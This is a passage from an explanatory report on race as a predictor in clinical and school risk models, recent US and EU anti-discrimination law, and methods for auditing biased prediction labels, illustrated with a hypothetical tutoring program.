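Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, tried to measure what patients gain from a race-aware model. They applied three such models, all recommended by clinical guidelines, to US survey and trial data. They calculated each person's race-blind score by averaging the risks the model would give that person as a member of each racial group. The race-blind scores underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer.

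To find out how much this mattered, they counted the benefit of treating or screening someone who has the disease as 1. The downside of the treatment or scan then equals t, the risk threshold at which doctors recommend it, because benefits and downsides should balance there. On average, a person with risk r gains r − t from being treated or screened. With a threshold of 7.5%, failing to treat someone with an 8% risk loses only 0.005 on this scale.

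| Decision | Risk threshold | People who get the same decision with and without race | Net benefit of race-blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra net benefit from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Adding race improved calibration considerably but barely improved decisions, because few people were close enough to a threshold for their recommendation to change, and those who were had little to gain or lose. Even in the racial group that gained the most, the extra benefit was at most 17 per 10,000.

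Including race in the equation mattered more when treatment was scarce. If only people with a heart risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, could have statins, adding race would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533. Missing someone with a 13% risk loses 0.055 of net benefit, eleven times as much as missing someone with an 8% risk. This implies that miscalibration is more serious for kidney transplants, which are scarce, than for statins, which any eligible patient can have.

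These results assume that the race-aware models are correct, because the researchers measured miscalibration against those models' predictions rather than against who fell ill. They acknowledge that adding race could make predictions worse if the label is biased, as it was when models were trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. Their race-blind scores are also averages of race-aware ones, and a new model with better predictors might need race even less.

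### When family history is less reliable

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) give a different argument for using race as a predictor. They studied 77,836 adults in twelve southern states, 69% of them Black, and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of the disease, compared with 8.4% of White participants, and Black participants were more likely to say they didn't know their family history. Yet Black participants had a slightly higher rate of colorectal cancer, 1.5% compared with 1.3%.

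A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants. A race-blind model has to use one figure for everyone, which in this case was 26%. It underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. The race-aware model, which let the effect of family history vary by race, was better calibrated for both groups. Its overall accuracy was only slightly higher, with an AUROC of 0.613 compared with 0.606, but the Black share of the highest-scoring half of participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Removing race from a screening tool like this one would therefore shift screening away from Black patients.

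Unreported family history can't be the whole explanation. Suppose one person in ten has a family history, which doubles their risk from 1.5% to 3%, but only half of them report it. Those who report it still have a 3% risk, and the risk among everyone else averages about 1.6%. A reported history should therefore still nearly double the risk, but among Black participants it did not. Some reports may have been wrong, or something else may have weakened the link. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they coded uncertain answers differently or added income, education and insurance to the model.

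The case for including race here depends on the label but not on the cause, and the most likely error in the label would strengthen it. If doctors miss more cancers in Black patients, the true gap is wider than the recorded one, and the condition that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derived for dropping a predictor would favor keeping race. However, Zink told Madhusoodanan, in *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, that race adjustment might not be needed where family histories are known to be good.

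### Arguments for taking race out

The racial categories in these equations are crude, so a model can be calibrated for Black patients on average and still be wrong for many of them. The 2012 lung equations took all their data on Black people from the United States, and at some sites investigators assigned every participant to the same race. Researchers applying these equations to US survey data treat Hispanic people as White. The old kidney equations had only two categories, so the estimate for a patient with one Black parent could differ by 16% depending on which race a clerk had recorded.

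Past inequality can also distort the data that models use to relate race to health. Reference values for healthy lungs come from volunteers, some of whom may have spent their lives breathing dirtier air. Hospitals use one heart-failure score to decide who gets intensive or specialty care. It rates Black patients as less likely to die because fewer of them died in the data used to build it. Coots and colleagues suggest that fewer may have died because the Black patients who got into the cardiology service were unusually well cared for. Patients who already had a cardiologist were more likely to get in, and Black patients were less likely to have one. In a hospital that serves poorer patients, the same score could direct care away from Black patients who are at high risk.

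Many critics would prefer to measure the social causes themselves, as PREVENT does using zip codes. But a zip code is also a crude category, and the 26% estimate for lung function suggests that measurable social conditions may explain only part of a racial gap. Cystatin C is a more convincing substitute because it is measured in the patient's own body.

Leaving race out of an algorithm does not guarantee equal care, as the hospital cost score showed. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023) reviewed 17 studies covering 18 algorithms, 14 of which did not use race. Thirteen of the algorithms preserved or worsened disparities. Three studies found that algorithms that used race reduced disparities. One of these was a kidney allocation system whose designers had included ethnicity for that purpose. Most of the studies were simulations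 on past data, so they provide better evidence of who would qualify for care than of who became healthier.

### Old adjustments in new models

Records produced by a race-adjusted equation still reflect the adjustment after race is removed from the equation. *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026) examines four ways in which race adjustment can enter a clinical AI model. Developers may use values already adjusted for race, include race itself, include other predictors that reveal it, or build separate models for each race. In all four, the obvious fix fails to eliminate the bias, often because of data left over from earlier practice.

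A Black patient whose creatinine stayed the same from 2020 to 2022 may have a GFR estimate that dropped by about 10% because the laboratory changed equations. A model trained on those records could treat the drop as a sign of worsening disease, even if its developer had deleted race from the data. Using the original creatinine results would solve this problem, if the hospital kept them. A similar fix is harder for medical images, from which some AI models can predict a patient's race even though doctors see no sign of it.

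### What the public prefers

Medical societies made most of these changes without much evidence of what patients wanted. In January 2026, researchers including Adibi and Sadatsafavi surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* reports that 40.0 to 47.6% preferred the race-specific versions of the lung, kidney and heart calculators, while 16.7 to 28.2% preferred race-free ones. Only 12.8% agreed that medicine should never use race, and 87.9% were comfortable with the use of race if a clinician explained why.

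Respondents were less comfortable with the use of zip or postal codes than with the use of race, which is a drawback for PREVENT because it can include zip codes. For a hypothetical cancer calculator, the share who were comfortable exceeded the share who were uncomfortable by 62 percentage points for race and by 14.5 points for postal codes. Depending on the calculator, 22.1% to 42.9% of respondents said the existing racial categories did not represent them well.

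The respondents were volunteers on an online survey platform, with a median age of 32, so the percentages don't represent any country's population. But a nationally representative survey of 1,750 US adults had a similar result, with 79.8% wanting their doctor to use all available information, including race. By contrast, of 66 US lung doctors in another survey, 64% preferred race-averaged equations and 9% recommended race-specific ones.

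## What the law says about race and biased labels

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race or another protected attribute, so a school or hospital risks it by using race in a model. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without adequate justification, whatever the motive, so a school or hospital risks it by using a race-blind model with a biased label. Since April 2025, federal agencies have been removing their own rules against disparate impact, which has reduced the legal risk from disparate impact but not from disparate treatment.

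### How the two ideas apply to a model

A model that uses race as a predictor can give different scores to two people whose files differ only in race. An institution that acts on those scores treats the two people differently because of race. This is disparate treatment, though better calibration may help justify it.

Disparate-impact law addresses rules that apply to everyone but burden one group more, like the cost cutoff in the invented hospital program, which required patients in group B to be sicker to get in. The Supreme Court first recognized this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII, the employment law, in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. The company in *Griggs* also used poor stand-ins, requiring a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests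 for its better jobs without evidence that either measured a person's ability to do them.

An employer can defend such a rule by showing business necessity, as Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains. A challenger can still win by pointing to an alternative that works as well and does less harm. If the label is biased, much of the dispute would be about this justification. A hospital could show that its score predicts cost accurately. A challenger could answer that the program exists to help sick people, and propose the model trained on chronic conditions as the less harmful alternative.

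### Race as a predictor in public schools

Public schools are part of government, so the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause applies to them. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids racial discrimination in any program that receives federal money. The two set the same standard for open uses of race, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025). A school that classifies students by race must pass strict scrutiny, which means showing that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

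Courts uphold few government uses of race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court largely ended affirmative action in college admissions. Because the case was about admissions, it doesn't directly settle whether a state may use race in a model that estimates who needs tutoring, but it does make such a model harder to defend.

Civil-rights advocates had already objected to Wisconsin's dropout scores on these grounds. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology told García Mathewson that government use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest." Woelfel was concerned that the scores might not have prevented any dropouts, though preventing them sounds like a compelling interest. Cody Venzke of the ACLU saw a potential civil-rights violation if the scores stigmatized students without demonstrably benefiting them,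 and recommended using aggregate data wherever it would serve the purpose.

The graduation study was too imprecise to show whether the scores helped. Under strict scrutiny, the state has to justify its use of race, so that uncertainty counts against it. The argument that the system was not narrowly tailored is stronger still, because Wisconsin could have directed money to struggling schools without using any student's race. A state would have a stronger defense if it had better evidence, including proof that leaving out race would give some students lower priority for help than they should have.

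### How agencies dropped disparate impact

Title VI forbids discrimination "on the ground of race." Regulations issued from 1964 onward went further and barred recipients of federal money from using methods with a discriminatory effect. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies. The Court assumed the regulations were valid without deciding the question.

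On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." The order told agencies to give such cases low priority, and according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, it pushed them to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing decrees. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII's ban still stands. But Title VI's effects rules were regulations, which agencies could try to rescind on their own.

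The Justice Department did so on December 10, 2025. It argued that the statute covers only intentional discrimination, and that a 2024 Supreme Court decision prevents agencies from interpreting a statute more broadly than its best reading. If courts agree, a later administration could not simply restore the old rules. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) adopted a matching rule on June 11, and the Labor Department's took effect on July 2, according to National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). The federal health department, HHS, followed on July 23.

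The change for schools came a day later, when the U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) took effect. In *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, Walsh and Sawchuk (2026) report that about 60 civil-rights and education groups condemned the rule. Critics also say the department broke the law by skipping the usual public comment period. In *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) consider a legal challenge likely.

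Suppose a district buys a race-blind dropout model that uses on-time graduation as its label, and that label understates Black students' need for help. The Education Department will no longer act on the effect alone, and *Sandoval* prevents families from suing under Title VI without evidence that someone intended to discriminate. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as part of such evidence. But if the district chose the label because the data were already in its files, it had a reason unrelated to race, so a disparity by itself is unlikely to be enough.

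Courts that use risk tools trained on arrests have never faced much constitutional pressure over that choice of label. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a racially unequal effect does not by itself violate equal protection.

The old regulations may have influenced school districts even when nobody enforced them. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, who used to work in the Education Department's civil-rights office, told Walsh and Sawchuk that districts considered disparate impact when writing policies because the regulations might be enforced later. That seems plausible, though Li offers no measure of how often it changed a policy.

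### The health-care rule

A 2024 federal regulation applies directly to clinical models. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (45 CFR 92.210) prohibits health providers and other covered organizations from discriminating through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The rule covers any automated or non-automated tool that supports clinical decisions, and providers that accept Medicare payments must comply, according to DLA Piper (2024).

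The rule still appears to apply in December 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 regulation, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 isn't among the parts listed in a June notice (Federal Register, 2026), and according to the notice, the other provisions remain in force. HHS's July rule changed its Title VI regulations, which are separate. HHS continues to enforce the underlying statute, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. In September, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations of Section 1557 and Title VI in admissions at Duke's medical school.

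Section 92.210 can miss biased labels because the duty to look for risky tools depends on a model's inputs, not on what it predicts. The duty probably would have covered the 2019 hospital cost score because the score used age and sex. It would not cover a model with none of the listed inputs, however biased its label. Only the general ban would apply to that model, and it is unclear from the ban's text whether an unintended effect counts as discrimination. HHS has retreated from disparate impact under Title VI, so enforcement over unintended effects is less likely.

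Hospitals may also have less information to work with. According to Healthcare Dive, federal health officials have proposed ending a requirement that software vendors supply "model cards," which describe the data behind clinical AI tools. The officials said they had seen no public evidence that the cards improved patient care.

### Loans and state law

Lenders may not use an applicant's race to set prices or approve loans. Until this year, the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also recognized disparate impact, through an "effects test." The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test as of July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The bureau says the statute never authorized it. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) counters that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted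 the test for 50 years. Courts may still side with the critics.

The change affects credit cards and personal loans, but the Fair Housing Act still supports disparate-impact claims over mortgages, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The online platform loans that Coots and colleagues audited are among those affected. The same federal rule restricts special credit programs that select customers by race or sex, as Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains. The rule therefore lowers lenders' legal risk from using a neutral model with unequal effects and raises their risk from running a program to offset those effects.

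State law now matters more. Mitropoulos and Hildonen note that the Education Department's rule leaves state civil-rights laws in force, and Consumer Finance Monitor names New Jersey as one of the states that recognize disparate impact in lending. A 2024 Illinois law, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. A developer that sells one model nationwide may therefore still have to test its effects. That requirement may not last, because the 2025 order also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

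### Whether correcting bias is itself discrimination

Opponents of disparate-impact law say it causes the racial distinctions it is meant to prevent. As the Justice Department sets out their argument, an organization can face liability for unequal outcomes that it never intended and may not know about, so it has to track outcomes by race to protect itself. If it finds a gap, the safest response may be to adjust decisions until the gap disappears, which means treating individuals differently because of race. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) says the theory requires policies "to rebalance outcomes along racial lines."

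This argument is strong against some fixes. A school that set a lower cutoff for one racial group would be making an explicit racial classification. But unequal outcomes alone were never supposed to decide a disparate-impact case, because an organization could justify its rule. Fear of litigation may have pushed organizations into racial balancing anyway, but the Justice Department describes that incentive without measuring how many organizations acted on it.

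The argument is much weaker against changing a label. A hospital that switches from ranking patients by cost to ranking them by illness applies one rule to everyone. The patients who lose places are the less sick ones, whatever their race. The hospital would have reason to make this change even if all its patients were White, because ranking by cost passed over sicker people. A better measure of need would also help rural Medicare patients, most of whom are White.

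A developer's motive for changing a label could still cause legal trouble. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than others. The Court distinguished this from designing a fair test before anyone takes it. By analogy, a developer is probably safer choosing a sound label at the start than replacing one after people have received scores. A developer who does replace a label is probably safer with evidence that the old one measured the wrong thing. *Ricci* was an employment case, so it offers only limited guidance for hospitals and schools.

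### Race data for audits

Leaving race out of a model is often the cautious legal choice, but an auditor still needs to know or estimate each person's race to compare groups.

The new US rules do not forbid audits, and Mitropoulos and Hildonen say schools' existing duties to retain data remain, but the rules weaken the incentive to audit. The Justice Department lists impact analysis among the burdens that disparate-impact liability imposed. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out the tension with the attorney general's July 2025 recommendation that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. A cautious lawyer might worry that an audit that finds a gap would give investigators a statistic they could use as evidence of intent, and that correcting the gap could lead to a claim that the organization acted because of race.

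European law also distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination, but it restricts the data itself more. The EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin and health data, as the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* notes. An audit like the 2019 hospital study would need both kinds of data.

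The EU's AI Act originally made an exception that let only providers, meaning developers, of "high-risk" systems process sensitive personal data, such as race, to detect bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, replaced it with a broader exception that also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate for the task. The organization must restrict access to the data, document why it needs them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

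It also may not give other parties access to the data, so the exception is a poor basis for an independent audit, though the GDPR's separate provisions for scientific research may sometimes help. Deleting the data could make it harder to repeat a test after the model changes. Permission to use data on ethnicity also doesn't help a school system that has never recorded it.

For now, most testing for bias is optional. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but the 2026 amendments postponed high-risk duties for many systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new permission for everyone else expressly creates no duty to test. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still pending in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), so the limits on sensitive data may change again.

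## Auditing a label against the thing it stands for

An organization can test a label directly when it has a better measure of the construct than the label its model predicts. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and colleagues, turns the method of the hospital cost study into a general four-step procedure. An organization lists its models, screens them for bias, retrains or suspends the biased ones, and sets up routines to prevent new problems.

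In this invented example, a school district has 100 tutoring places and gives them to the ninth-graders a model predicts will be referred to a counselor most often over the coming year. The district wants to know whether this is fair to two groups of students, A and B.

### Finding out what a model predicts

Few organizations have a complete list of their models. Obermeyer and colleagues advise asking staff in every department, and counting as an algorithm any quantitative information meant to inform a decision, even a simple point score. Searching databases for words like "score", "risk" and "index" can turn up more. A senior executive should be responsible for the list and work with a varied committee. One health plan's committee included patients.

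The auditors then write down which recorded variable each model actually predicts, and over what period. Finding this out can take some persistence. In the playbook's example, the head of a hospital team calls a product a "risk engine" and can say only that it predicts risk. According to the developer's promotional material, it predicts medical spending over the next year.

The ideal target depends on the decision the model will inform. The district's tutors help with coursework, so the program needs to find students who are struggling with it and could do better with help. A referral is an adult's decision to send a student to a counselor. It may follow a fight or a death in the family, and a quiet student who is failing algebra may never get one. If the district used the same model to plan its counselors' workload, referrals would be a sensible target.

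The playbook lists several health-care models whose two targets differ:

| Model and its use | Ideal target | Actual target | Why groups may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments, for scheduling | Patient chooses not to come | Any missed appointment | Barriers to getting to a clinic are unequal |
| Disease onset, for preventive care | New disease | Diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies with doctors, billing and insurance |
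| Mobility score, for hospital discharge | Unable to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | Poor mobility is harder to manage on a low income |
| Emergency triage | Condition that needs immediate attention | Nurse's rating and expected use of resources | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |

The last column gives reasons for suspicion, which help an auditor decide what to test first.

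The decision also determines which errors matter most. Quickly examining an emergency patient who turns out to be fine does little harm, but a missed heart attack can be fatal. In an audit of triage at a large medical center, Obermeyer and colleagues therefore asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, and looked for those conditions in patients' records. The existing triage system caught them much more often in White patients than in Black patients. In a program with a fixed number of places, a mistaken selection takes a place from someone else, so it matters more whether equal scores mean equal need.

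### Comparing need at equal scores

The equal-score test checks whether people with the same score have the same average need in each group. If M is the measure of need, R the score and G the group, an unbiased score satisfies

E[M | R = s, G = A] = E[M | R = s, G = B]

E is the average over the people who meet the conditions after the bar. M should cover the period the score is supposed to predict, as it did when Obermeyer and colleagues ran this test in the hospital study.

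To run the test, an auditor sorts people by score into tenths or hundredths and plots the average need in each band, with a separate line for each group. In the district, students in group A with scores at the cutoff went on to fail an average of 2.0 courses, while those in group B failed 2.6. A student in B therefore had to be failing 30% more courses to get the same score.

A gap like this could be due to chance. Suppose that 120 students in A and 80 in B have scores close to the cutoff, and that the number of failed courses has a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. The standard error of the gap is

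√(1.5² ÷ 120 + 1.5² ÷ 80) ≈ 0.22

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 courses. With a quarter as many students, it would run from −0.2 to 1.4, and the district couldn't rule out equal need. It could combine several years of records, or include students further from the cutoff, but the second option makes the comparison less exact.

The playbook suggests comparing the average need of everyone above the cutoff, for instance in the top 2% of scores. This comparison can show a gap between groups even when the score is fair. Suppose that, in both groups, students just above the cutoff fail two courses and students at the very top fail four. If three-quarters of the selected students in A are just above the cutoff but only half of those in B are, and the rest are at the very top, the averages are 2.5 and 3.0, even though students with the same score have the same need in both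 groups. Comparing students in a narrow band of scores around the cutoff mostly avoids this problem.

Auditors should choose the cutoff before they look at the results, and the obvious choice is the one the program uses. Someone who tests all 100 percentiles can expect about five "significant" gaps even if the score is fair. The full graph is still useful because the cutoff will move if the district gets money for more places.

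Past tutoring can also distort the test. If it worked, students above the cutoff failed fewer courses than they would have without it. To avoid this, the district can use records from before the program began or look only at students just below the cutoff.

### Checking the comparison measure

The test can fail if the comparison measure has the same fault as the label. Suppose, as in the cost example, that each unit of need adds k to the label, and that it also adds m to the comparison measure. Both rates can differ by group. Then at any given score

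measured need in B ÷ measured need in A = (k_A ÷ k_B) × (m_B ÷ m_A)

The first factor is the true ratio of need, which was 1.25 when a unit of need cost $1,000 in A and $800 in B. If doctors also record only 80% as many diagnoses in B for the same amount of illness, the second factor is 0.8 and the product is 1. An auditor who used recorded diagnoses would then find no bias.

In the district, the measured ratio is 2.6 ÷ 2.0, or 1.3. If teachers hold both groups to the same standard when they fail students, the whole gap comes from the referrals. But if teachers are 30% more likely to fail students in B for the same work, the two groups need the same amount of help and the bias is in the grades. If teachers tend to pass struggling students in B, the true ratio is higher than 1.3.

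*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) gives an example of how a shared fault can mislead. The paper compared five methods for choosing whose data to collect next, judging each by the gap in a model's accuracy between men and women. Uncertainty sampling looked the fairest of the five when the researchers measured accuracy against the biased labels, but it was the least fair when they measured accuracy against the construct the labels stood for.

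The best protection is several measures that are unlikely to share a fault. The district could add a standardized test marked by outsiders, which doesn't depend on teachers' grading, though it leaves out students who were absent that day. If grades and the test both show students in B doing worse at the same score, teachers' grading habits become a less likely explanation.

### Training the same model on another label

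The second test is whether models that differ only in their labels select different people. The district trains one model to predict referrals and another to predict failed courses, using the same students, predictors and algorithm for both. It then ranks the students with each model and compares the two top-100 lists.

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, provide a convenient notation. Let Top(i, L) be 1 if person i ranks among the top K under the model trained on label L, and 0 otherwise. For two labels, L₁ and L₂,

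places for group B under L = sum of Top(i, L) over everyone in B

share of places that don't change = (1 ÷ K) × sum of Top(i, L₁) × Top(i, L₂) over everyone

Both models have to rank students whose outcomes they were not trained on, because a model can partly memorize its training data. A random split works if all of a student's records go into the same part. Testing on a later year's students is harder but closer to how the district will use the model, so we will assume the district does that.

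The referral model gives students in group B 30 of the 100 places, and the failed-courses model gives them 41. The two lists share 72 students, so 28 places go to different students, although group B gains only 11 overall. Of the 28 students who lose a place, 22 are in A and 6 in B, and of the 28 who gain one, 11 are in A and 17 in B.

Some reshuffling would have happened anyway, because two models of the same label can be almost equally accurate and still rank people differently. The district can find out how much by retraining the referral model on new training sets drawn at random from its old files. Suppose the resulting lists typically share 88 students and give group B between 27 and 33 places. An overlap of 72 students and a group B count of 41 are then well outside the range that chance in the training data would produce.

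Watson-Daniels and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the synthetic version of the hospital data. The share of each of the three outcomes found in the top 3% of patients varied by less than 5 percentage points from one model to another, but the Black share of that group varied by more than 10 points. They found that changing the label could change who was selected considerably more than switching between nearly equally good models of the same label.

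Some agencies already use mixtures of labels. A tool that ranks homeless people for housing in Allegheny County adds up predictions of three events: inpatient mental-health care, a jail booking and at least four emergency-room visits. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the mixture that would put the most Black patients in the hospital's top group, and found one that gave chronic conditions 95% of the weight and total cost 5%. This shows how much freedom the designers had in choosing a label, but a mixture chosen for its effect on the group's racial makeup isn't necessarily a better measure of need, and it could be harder to defend in court.

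A first comparison of labels may not need much data. Gulamali and colleagues applied their metric to the hospital's three labels using 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, who made up 3% of those available.

### What the tutoring audit settles

The two tests show that students in B fail more courses than students in A with the same score, and that predicting failed courses would give B more of the places. They don't show the cause, which may be that counselors overlook students in B or that parents in A ask for more referrals. They also don't show that 41 is the right number, since that depends on whether failed courses measure the need for tutoring equally well in both groups.

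The district should repeat the equal-score test on the new model, as Obermeyer and colleagues advise. But the gap in failed courses will probably shrink simply because the new model was trained to predict failed courses. A better check would use a measure the district kept out of training, such as the outside test.

### Retraining, suspending and preventing

Switching labels is the playbook's preferred repair because an auditor who has found the bias usually already has the data for a better label, as in the hospital study. Obermeyer and colleagues write that retrained models in their experience "just work better, for everyone." It is fairer to say that the program works better for its stated purpose, since it can't literally work better for everyone when places are limited and 28 students lose theirs.

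Sometimes the better label exists for only some people. One of the playbook's partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to patients with high blood sugar. A model trained on all patients would have treated anyone without a test result as healthy, so the partner trained its model only on tested patients and used it to score everyone. It planned to send home-testing kits to the untested patients with the highest scores. The kits matter because untested patients may differ from tested ones in ways the model can't detect. In early results, the patients the model identified were disproportionately people of color and residents of poorer neighborhoods.

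If no repair works, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend suspending the model. An organization should first consider what will replace the model, because the replacement may be harder to audit, as it was in Wisconsin.

To prevent new problems, the playbook recommends a permanent team, a safe way for staff to report concerns, and regular audits. Each model's documentation should record both targets and how well the model predicts each one for different groups. A new audit may be needed when, for example, a hospital buys new imaging equipment or starts using a model on children. The advice is sensible, but the playbook supports it with examples from partners and doesn't compare organizations that followed it with organizations that didn't.

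### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

A study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues (2021) is a second real case of changing the label. Doctors usually grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 4 that researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report much more knee pain than others with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grades miss something inside the knee.

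To find out, Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported, using only their X-rays. They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 US patients for training and 11,320 from another 1,295 patients for testing. Pain was scored from 0 to 100. They then fitted

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

where b is the gap in pain that remains between groups after adjusting for severity. They estimated it without any measure of severity, then with the radiologists' grade, and then with the network's score.

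| Groups compared | Gap in pain score, no adjustment | Adjusted for radiologists' grade | Adjusted for network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network for 43% (95% confidence interval: 33 to 56%). Much of the extra pain therefore seems to have a cause visible in the knee.

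The network could have reached this result by a shortcut. Some AI models can recognize race from medical images, so it might have learned that Black patients report more pain and predicted more pain for them. Pierson and colleagues found that its score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, which shows that it learned more than race. They found better evidence against the shortcut when they trained a network without any Black patients. That network could not learn how Black patients' pain differed, yet it still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. The researchers credit the diversity of the data for the improvement, though a shortcut could explain part of it.

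This study compares a network with human graders, so it isn't a pure test of rival labels. Besides its main task of predicting pain, the network also learned to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the X-ray. It is weak at predicting any one person's pain, explaining 16% of the variation, compared with 10% for the grades.

The new score could affect who gets a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that required both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis, with the same number of knees classed as severe under both measures. Of Black patients' knees, 11% qualified under the radiologists' grades and 22% under the network's score. Surgeons also weigh other factors, and the study didn't test whether the additional patients would benefit. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the study as its main case because the researchers built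 the network to remedy a disparity.

Later research supports the pattern in pain but has not settled how well the network works elsewhere. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 patients from Emory, a health system in the southern United States, into three clusters by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. Black patients made up 54% of the cluster whose pain was out of proportion to their X-rays, compared with about 30% of each of the others. Patients in that cluster were less likely to get a knee replacement over time than those in the cluster with the most joint damage, even after adjusting for grade and pain. The study did not look for causes of pain that the grades had missed. Researchers could test the network on new patients using the same collection of X-rays,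 described in *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024).

Such tests are rare in this field. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of models that predict how a knee will worsen. All but one trained on the dataset that Pierson and colleagues had used, and only 27% tested a model on outside data, where the median AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.75. Only two studies used worsening symptoms alone as the label, while eight used surgery. The models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUROC, 0.87, but Gillani and colleagues warn that whether a patient has surgery also depends on access to care.

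### Recent audits of systems in use

UC Davis Health, a California hospital system, audited its own model for predicting hospital stays and emergency visits. After twelve months, the team found that the model underpredicted these events for African American and Hispanic patients (UC Davis Health, 2025). Gupta, Sasaki and Crase report in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* that calibration also differed for people in disadvantaged neighborhoods. In response, the team looked for the cutoff that would best reduce the underprediction.

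Lowering the cutoff includes more of the patients whom the model underrates, but it doesn't change the order of patients, so it doesn't help them when places are limited. The audit also compared predictions with the model's actual target. This was a useful check of the model but not of the label, because a patient who needed care but stayed away from the hospital would count as a correct low prediction.

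The 2025 study of rural Medicare patients came closer to testing a label by comparing urban and rural death rates within each tenth of the spending scores, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New Managed Care Findings from University of Pennsylvania Discussed*.

In October 2026, *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposed doing this work before deployment, in a "proxy audit." The developer and the health system would jointly examine what the target measures and for whom, under independent supervision. The health system would then keep reporting who enrolled, because even a fair list can lead to unequal enrollment if some patients are harder to reach or don't trust the program.

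### What a better label can't fix

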